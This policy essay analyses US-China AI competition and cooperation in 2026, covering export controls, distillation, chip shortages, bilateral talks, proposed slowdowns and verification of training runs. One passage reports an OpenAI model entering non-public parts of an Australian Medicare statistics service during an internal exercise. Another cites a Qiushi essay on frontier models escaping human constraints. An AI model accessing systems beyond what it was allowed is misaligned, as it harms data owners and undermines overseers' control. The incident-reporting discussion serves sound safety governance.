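The US government cited national security for its order to suspend access to Fable 5. Anthropic thought the order might come from a "misunderstanding" over security flaws in the model, according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law.

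The government allowed a partial return of Mythos 5 in late June and withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). He wrote publicly that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic began restoring access on July 1.

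The order would have done little against distillation as a whole, even if it stopped Chinese labs from distilling Fable while it lasted, as Uren thinks. Most of the campaigns targeted Anthropic's Opus models, which the order didn't cover.

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried a more general approach, the AI Diffusion Rule, which included controls on exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration never enforced it, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule formally repeals those controls. Controls on weights also don't prevent distillation, because a distiller needs only the model's answers.

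### Whether the chip controls failed

The first argument that the controls failed is that Chinese labs narrowed the capability gap under controls meant to widen it. By Sebastian Raschka's measure, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind the best closed models when it came out, and Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind.

Critics add that scarcity made the labs more efficient. The H800's slow connections could have left DeepSeek's chips waiting for data, so its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication. DeepSeek and Moonshot have since found ways to handle long texts with less memory and computation, which a lab with unlimited chips might not have developed.

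But American labs can read DeepSeek's papers too. A method that lets DeepSeek do twice as much with each chip lets Anthropic do the same, and Anthropic has more chips. Greater efficiency helps a lab with few chips catch up only if its rivals are slow to adopt the same methods or have nothing comparable.

The Chinese labs' success is also poor evidence that China doesn't need American chips, because the labs had many of them. DeepSeek used H800s that Nvidia had sold legally, and Alibaba's subsidiary rented computing power in Southeast Asia. Their access to these chips is good evidence that the controls had gaps.

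Chinese developers have said that limited computing power holds them back. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told an interviewer in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek wrote in its December 2025 report on V3.2 that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power. Lin Junyang, then head of Alibaba's Qwen team, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of its computing power, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research. In November Alibaba forecast slower growth in AI revenue in 2027 and said it was counting on its own chips to soften the effect of the US limits, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

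Companies may exaggerate a shortage to win subsidies from Beijing or to excuse a weak product. Still, several companies have made these statements over more than two years, and a company that wants customers or investors has little reason to admit a shortage. Moonshot also turned away new subscribers in July, which cost it money.

Estimates of each country's computing power support the same conclusion, though they are rough. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the US had about 75% of the computing power in their dataset in March 2025 and China about 15%. The dataset covered only a small part of the world's AI computing power. It also classified machines by location, so chips that Alibaba rented in Johor would have counted as Malaysian.

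China's own chips don't yet make up for the ones it can't buy. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who supports the controls, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's output would grow faster than Huawei's. Huawei lags partly because separate controls prevent its manufacturers from buying the most advanced chip-making machines.

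A simple calculation turns a gap in computing power into a delay. Suppose the computing power behind the best models, including gains from better methods, grows by a factor of g each year. A lab with R times less than its rivals is then behind by:

delay in years = log R / log g

If g is 10 and R is 5, the delay is about 8 months, and each halving of a lab's computing power adds about 3.6 months. If g is 5, the delay is a year and each halving adds about 5 months. Most measured lags are shorter, between two and seven months. Chinese labs may have made up the difference through rented chips, distillation, clever engineering or training aimed at the tests. The calculation also assumes that labs in both countries split their computing power between training and serving customers in the same way, which they may not.

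These figures support the view that Chinese labs would be closer to the frontier if they had more chips. They don't show that the controls caused the whole shortage. American companies also spend far more on computing, and Beijing itself discouraged purchases of the H20. Without controls, Chinese labs would have bought more chips, but probably not as many as their American rivals.

### Where distillation can replace chips

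Anthropic attributes the Chinese labs' progress under the controls partly to distillation. Distillation can save a lot of computing, most clearly at the start of reinforcement learning. If a model solves a problem once in 50 attempts with a teacher model's help but once in 10,000 without it, a lab without a teacher needs about 200 times as much computing for the same chance of solving it.

The reverse is also true, since a lab with plenty of chips can use its own model to produce the solutions, practice tasks and grades.

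Distillation helps much less with the rest of a lab's work. Even with Claude's answers as training data, a lab needs its own chips to train a base model, generate the model's attempts in reinforcement learning and experiment with new architectures.

Cutting off distillation and chips together should hurt a lab more than cutting them off years apart. A lab that loses access to Claude's reasoning needs more computing power to replace it, and the November rule makes that computing power harder to rent. Z.ai may already be in this position, since a person familiar with GLM-5.5 blamed both for the model's delay.

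Distillation is probably too small a part of a model like K3 to explain how Moonshot got so close to the frontier under the controls, and rented chips explain more of it. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expects the six months between its releases to at least double if it loses all its overseas computing. By contrast, when OpenAI and Anthropic blocked its access to their models, Moonshot reportedly just switched to others.

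If Moonshot's release dates depend mainly on computing power, a doubled interval between releases implies that at least half of the computing power it uses for new models is overseas. The capability lag, which was 64 days for K3.1 Pro, would grow to about 8 months after a six-month wait for the next model and 14 months after a year's wait. Other Chinese labs would probably publish a better model in the meantime, though those that rent chips abroad face the same rule.

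The forecast comes from anonymous sources, and Moonshot has an interest in showing that the rule hurts, since BIS is taking comments on it until January. The forecast also describes a complete loss of overseas computing, but under the rule BIS can grant licences and labs can still rent computing below the limit.

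## Whether the US can restrict China and cooperate with it

The US restricted China and held talks with it in one week of November 2026. On November 16 the US Commerce Department issued its rule against Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad. Three days later Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, where Xi called for AI to stay under human control. On November 23 the department put an Alibaba subsidiary on the Entity List. Restrictions therefore don't rule out talks, but the governments' agreements so far require little of either country, and restrictions would hinder any agreement that required them to open labs or data centres to each other.

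### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held one round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. That November Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Little followed in 2025. In July the Trump administration published an AI plan that called for countering Chinese influence in international bodies. The same week, the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October, China's official summary of the meeting listed AI among several promising areas for joint work.

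The talks became more serious in 2026. In May, the month Trump visited Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described discussions about guardrails for the most powerful models, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first formal dialogue took place in New York on September 20, during a round of trade negotiations. Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The same officials therefore discuss AI safety and bargain over tariffs, which makes it easy to trade concessions on one for concessions on the other.

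Later that week, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ slightly. Their accounts have differed more since then.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
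| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Next session | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Testing models before release | Bessent expects the two sides to exchange practices | Not listed in the public summary |
| Military use | Both leaders agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that uses AI | Xi said AI must always remain under human control |

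Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence". The White House said both sides had agreed to use that name, but the Chinese statement kept the ordinary term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

The difference over military use matters more. Bessent announced that agreement on television the day after the Shenzhen meeting, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains only Xi's general remark about human control. Bessent also said at one point that humans would take part in "any military decisions" and at another that no "major military operation" would start without a human. If a general ordered a battle and a drone then chose its own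 target, that would break the first rule but might satisfy the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

The incident channel is also unfinished. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff it, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert. Xinhua's readout of the Shenzhen meeting mentions neither the channel nor a new session of the dialogue. Existing lines can also fail, as in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US shot down a Chinese balloon.

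CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) said the September summit fell short of a major breakthrough, but reported that analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. That assessment seems fair, since the governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but neither has accepted a limit on what its companies may build.

Xi has publicly supported limits on AI more than Trump has. According to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), Xi urged safeguards at the White House in September while Trump resisted curbs. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes the same disagreement in November. Xi's public support doesn't show that China is more careful in practice, because the country that is behind gives up less by accepting limits.

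### Restrictions before and after the summits

In June 2026, between Trump's visit to Beijing and Xi's to Washington, the US reportedly held back a plan to blacklist more than 100 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, to avoid escalation. It had reason to expect a strong response. In late September 2025, the Commerce Department had extended its Entity List export restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed one. Ten days later, China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, metals used in motors, missiles and chip-making machines. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. Trump threatened 100% tariffs, and by the end of October both governments had agreed to suspend their measures for a year. In September 2026, negotiators discussed extending that arrangement, according to Global Times.

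The June decision suggests that the US can hold back restrictions because it wants good relations or fears losing access to rare earths. It still threatened Moonshot in July and issued the joint advisory on distillation about two weeks before Xi's state visit. China warned of countermeasures that September, but Xi made the trip anyway.

The November rule followed the same pattern. On November 17, the day after the department issued it, the Chinese Foreign Ministry called it "typical economic coercion" and promised "necessary steps", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed and threatened countermeasures if the US insisted "on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).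 Neither ministry said what it would do or when.

The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the leaders held hands and briefly hugged, although the disputes over AI chips and export controls were unresolved. Xinhua's readout doesn't mention chips. Alibaba's subsidiary was listed four days after they met, with another meeting expected in Miami in December.

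Beijing may not tolerate every restriction. It had good reason to avoid a public quarrel that week because it was hosting 20 other economies in Shenzhen, and the rule's grace period for existing data centres lasts until February. If Chinese labs lose most of their overseas computing after that, Beijing will have more reason to carry out its threat.

### The argument that controls come first

People who want controls before concessions argue that a lead gives the US both bargaining power and time to deal with dangers.

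There is good evidence that a lead can give defenders time, since the organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview could look for flaws before any open model did comparable work. If a Chinese lab had published the weights of such a model first, attackers and defenders would have gained access to it at the same time.

But extra time makes AI safer only if someone uses it for that purpose. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A government that won't slow down because it wants to protect its lead isn't using that lead to make AI safer, although its companies may still do so.

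Bessent said in May that he didn't think the two countries would be discussing AI at all if China were ahead. The Cold War offers some support for the idea that bargaining power helps. In 1983 NATO began stationing new medium-range missiles in Europe, and the Soviet Union walked out of talks about such weapons. It returned in 1985, and in 1987 both sides agreed to destroy the whole class. In that case, pressure interrupted the talks but later led to a better agreement.

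By contrast, the US and the Soviet Union agreed on the first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers and neither side expected to get far ahead. Two cases are too few to settle the matter, and missiles are much easier to count than AI models. Still, both cases show that countries can reach an agreement whether or not one of them has a large lead.

Bessent's remark is also a better explanation of Washington's willingness to talk than of Beijing's. Xi asked for cooperation on AI safety at both autumn meetings, so China's reluctance to discuss the subject doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. American bargaining power could still help secure specific Chinese commitments, such as inspections, but only if the US were willing to loosen its controls in return. It has done this before. In July 2025 American officials described the renewed sale of Nvidia's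 H20 chips as part of a deal for Chinese rare-earth magnets. The US has not publicly offered a similar deal for AI safety commitments.

### The argument that controls destroy trust

Critics of export controls reply that China won't share information about its most powerful models with a government that is trying to weaken its industry. Beijing has cut off talks with Washington over other disputes. It suspended climate talks and several military contacts in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution also expects distrust to hinder cooperation on AI, according to EconoTimes.

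But both suspensions were about Taiwan, which Beijing treats as a question of sovereignty. Chip controls have been in force since October 2022, and in that time China has joined the Geneva talks, accepted the statement on nuclear weapons and set up the 2026 dialogue. So the controls have not destroyed the trust needed for talks, but they may have lowered it too far for inspections or exchanges of sensitive results, which the two governments haven't publicly attempted.

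Critics also argue that controls push China to build its own chip industry, which would leave the US with less influence later. Chinese companies have placed few orders for the H200, the best chip they can buy with a licence. Reuters reports that Bessent attributes this to their efforts to build a Chinese alternative. If Chinese companies don't buy the chips even when Washington allows sales, loosening the controls may no longer win back the market.

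Defenders of controls can answer that China wanted its own chips long before 2022. It created a national investment fund for them in 2014 and made them a target of its industrial plan a year later. Defenders can also cite Bessent, who thinks Chinese chips are "probably many years behind". Both points are reasonable, but the critics may still be partly right. The controls probably sped up an existing policy by giving Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips that were worse than Nvidia's.

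If so, the controls gain the US time now but lose it some influence later. That is a good trade for someone who expects the most dangerous AI within two or three years, since Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by then. It looks much worse to someone who expects the competition to last for decades.

### Slowing down when rivals keep going

Some of the people who build the most advanced models want to slow their development. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "deliberately" pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research. International participation matters because an effort without China would leave out the labs closest in capability to the American ones.

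In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and he gave details in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants the US to require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the labs and give the government power to block risky training. Under his plan, a lab would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would serve the companies it regulates.

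An American law wouldn't bind Moonshot or Z.ai, so the length of the American lead limits how long American labs can wait without losing it. Suppose the lead is L days, the wait lasts P days, and rivals progress during the wait at a fraction s of their usual speed. Then:

lead after the wait = L − sP

On December 3 the best open model was 93 days behind the best public closed one. If rivals kept their usual speed, a 90-day wait would reduce that lead to 3 days. If they slowed to half speed because they rely partly on American models and papers, 48 days would remain. Amodei's wait would probably shorten the lead by less than this, because a lab could continue its research with older models during it. The labs are also further ahead than the public comparison shows, because they have unreleased models.

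Labs would, however, have to wait again for each big advance. A three-month lead covers about one full wait of 90 days, whereas the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would cover four to eight. For Anthropic, chip controls therefore complement a slowdown, since they would create the lead that the waits use up. If the controls don't produce such a lead, repeated waits will require either China's agreement or American acceptance that Chinese labs may catch up.

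### Why open weights complicate an agreement

Even if both governments agreed to stop training stronger models, people would keep the open models they already have and could improve them. Post-training took only a tiny share of the computing for DeepSeek V3, so an agreement that limited only very large training runs would not have covered it. Developers now use much more computing for post-training, but a company in a third country could still train K3.1 Pro further for a particular task and stay far below the limit.

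Open models that trail the frontier also limit what a pause there can achieve. Suppose a closed model gains the ability to attack a new kind of target in January, and open models follow six months later. If American labs paused in January to give defenders time, defenders would have until July. A longer pause would not keep that ability from attackers any longer, although it could delay the next one. Keeping the ability out of public hands for longer would require both Chinese developers and American ones such as Amazon to withhold their weights.

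Any agreement on training would therefore have to come with an agreement on releases. The release agreement would burden Chinese labs more, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models closed anyway, while publishing weights is central to how Moonshot and Z.ai compete. The Chinese government would probably ask for something in return.

Chinese officials increasingly acknowledge the risks. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence*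 (2026). In the same month, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering an AI system's whole life.

Official Chinese opinion on open weights is divided, and Xi's July speech called for both openness and control. In September 2025, a government-backed standards committee published a safety framework warning that flaws in an open model can spread to everything built on it, and that criminals can adapt such models. An essay and a framework don't bind anyone, and China may gain diplomatically from sounding more responsible than Trump. A rule that delayed a Chinese company's release would be much better evidence that Beijing is willing to make sacrifices for safety.

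### What each form of cooperation would reveal

Governments that distrust each other can start with cooperation that reveals little. Chan suggests limited exchanges of technical information that leave out sensitive details, according to EconoTimes. The table lists four possible forms of cooperation, roughly from least to most revealing.

| Form | What each side would reveal | Where something similar exists |
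|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | That a model failed, and roughly what it can do | California's law on frontier AI |
| Shared tests for dangerous abilities | Test methods and scores, perhaps the questions | Joint tests by American and British institutes |
| Thresholds for open release | A model's scores before its launch | OpenAI's test of gpt-oss; Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 |
| Verification of large training runs | Where the chips are and what they do | None between the two countries |

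**Incident reporting** would prevent some misunderstandings and has few drawbacks. OpenAI has disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. The company found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. If the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Beijing might have mistaken the intrusion for an American attack. Christopher LaRoche warns of this kind of error in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, summarised by EconoTimes, and says the two countries lack shared criteria for when to notify each other.

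Criteria for which incidents to report can be written down. In 1971 the US and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of, among other things, any unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. A 2025 California law requires AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, including those in which loss of control over a model causes death or injury. A channel between Washington and Beijing would need a shorter deadline and a lower threshold, since the Medicare intrusion injured nobody. The main drawback of reporting is embarrassment, although a detailed report could also expose a weakness that the other side might exploit.

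**Shared tests** would reveal more. A good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon itself contains dangerous information, and a method for getting the most out of a model in a hacking test would also help an attacker. The two sides could exchange general methods and thresholds while keeping the test questions secret.

Because GLM-5.2 has open weights, CAISI could test it without Z.ai's help, but Chinese testers can't test Claude without Anthropic's. The US already knows a good deal about the dangers of Chinese models, so China has more to gain from an exchange. Anthropic could run a Chinese test itself and report the score, though Beijing would have to trust the result.

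Scientists from both countries already cooperate at a more general level. Experts nominated by both governments advised on the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, and researchers from both countries helped draw up a list of safety research priorities in Singapore that spring. In July 2025 the group that includes Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao met in Shanghai and called for red lines that outsiders can verify. This work shows that experts can agree on which risks to worry about, but it has not given either government access to the other's unreleased models.

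**Thresholds for open release** would commit developers to keeping a model's weights private if it scored above an agreed level on such tests with its safeguards removed. OpenAI voluntarily applied a similar limit to gpt-oss, while Z.ai only delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights. Once weights were published, anyone could repeat the test and catch a developer that had understated its score. But nobody could recall the weights, so discovery would only deter future violations.

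**Verification of large training runs** would matter most for a slowdown and be the hardest to arrange. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the weights they are training. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips, and developers would have to show that the records matched a declared training run. The sample could be small. If a secret run used 5% of all declared chips, checking 60 at random would give inspectors about a 95% chance of finding at least one involved in it.

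This works only if inspectors know where all the chips are, and export controls make that harder. A Chinese company that declared smuggled chips would give the US evidence for its next blacklist. As China makes more of its own chips, inspectors also learn less from Nvidia's sales records. Beijing is also suspicious of monitoring devices in American hardware. In July 2025, after members of Congress proposed requiring exported chips to report their location, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had a backdoor.

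The US could reduce this conflict by promising not to base sanctions on what companies declare, perhaps by setting a period in which they could declare chips without penalty. That would reward some past smuggling, which supporters of controls would dislike. Without such a promise, Chinese companies would have good reason to hide the chips that inspectors most need to find.
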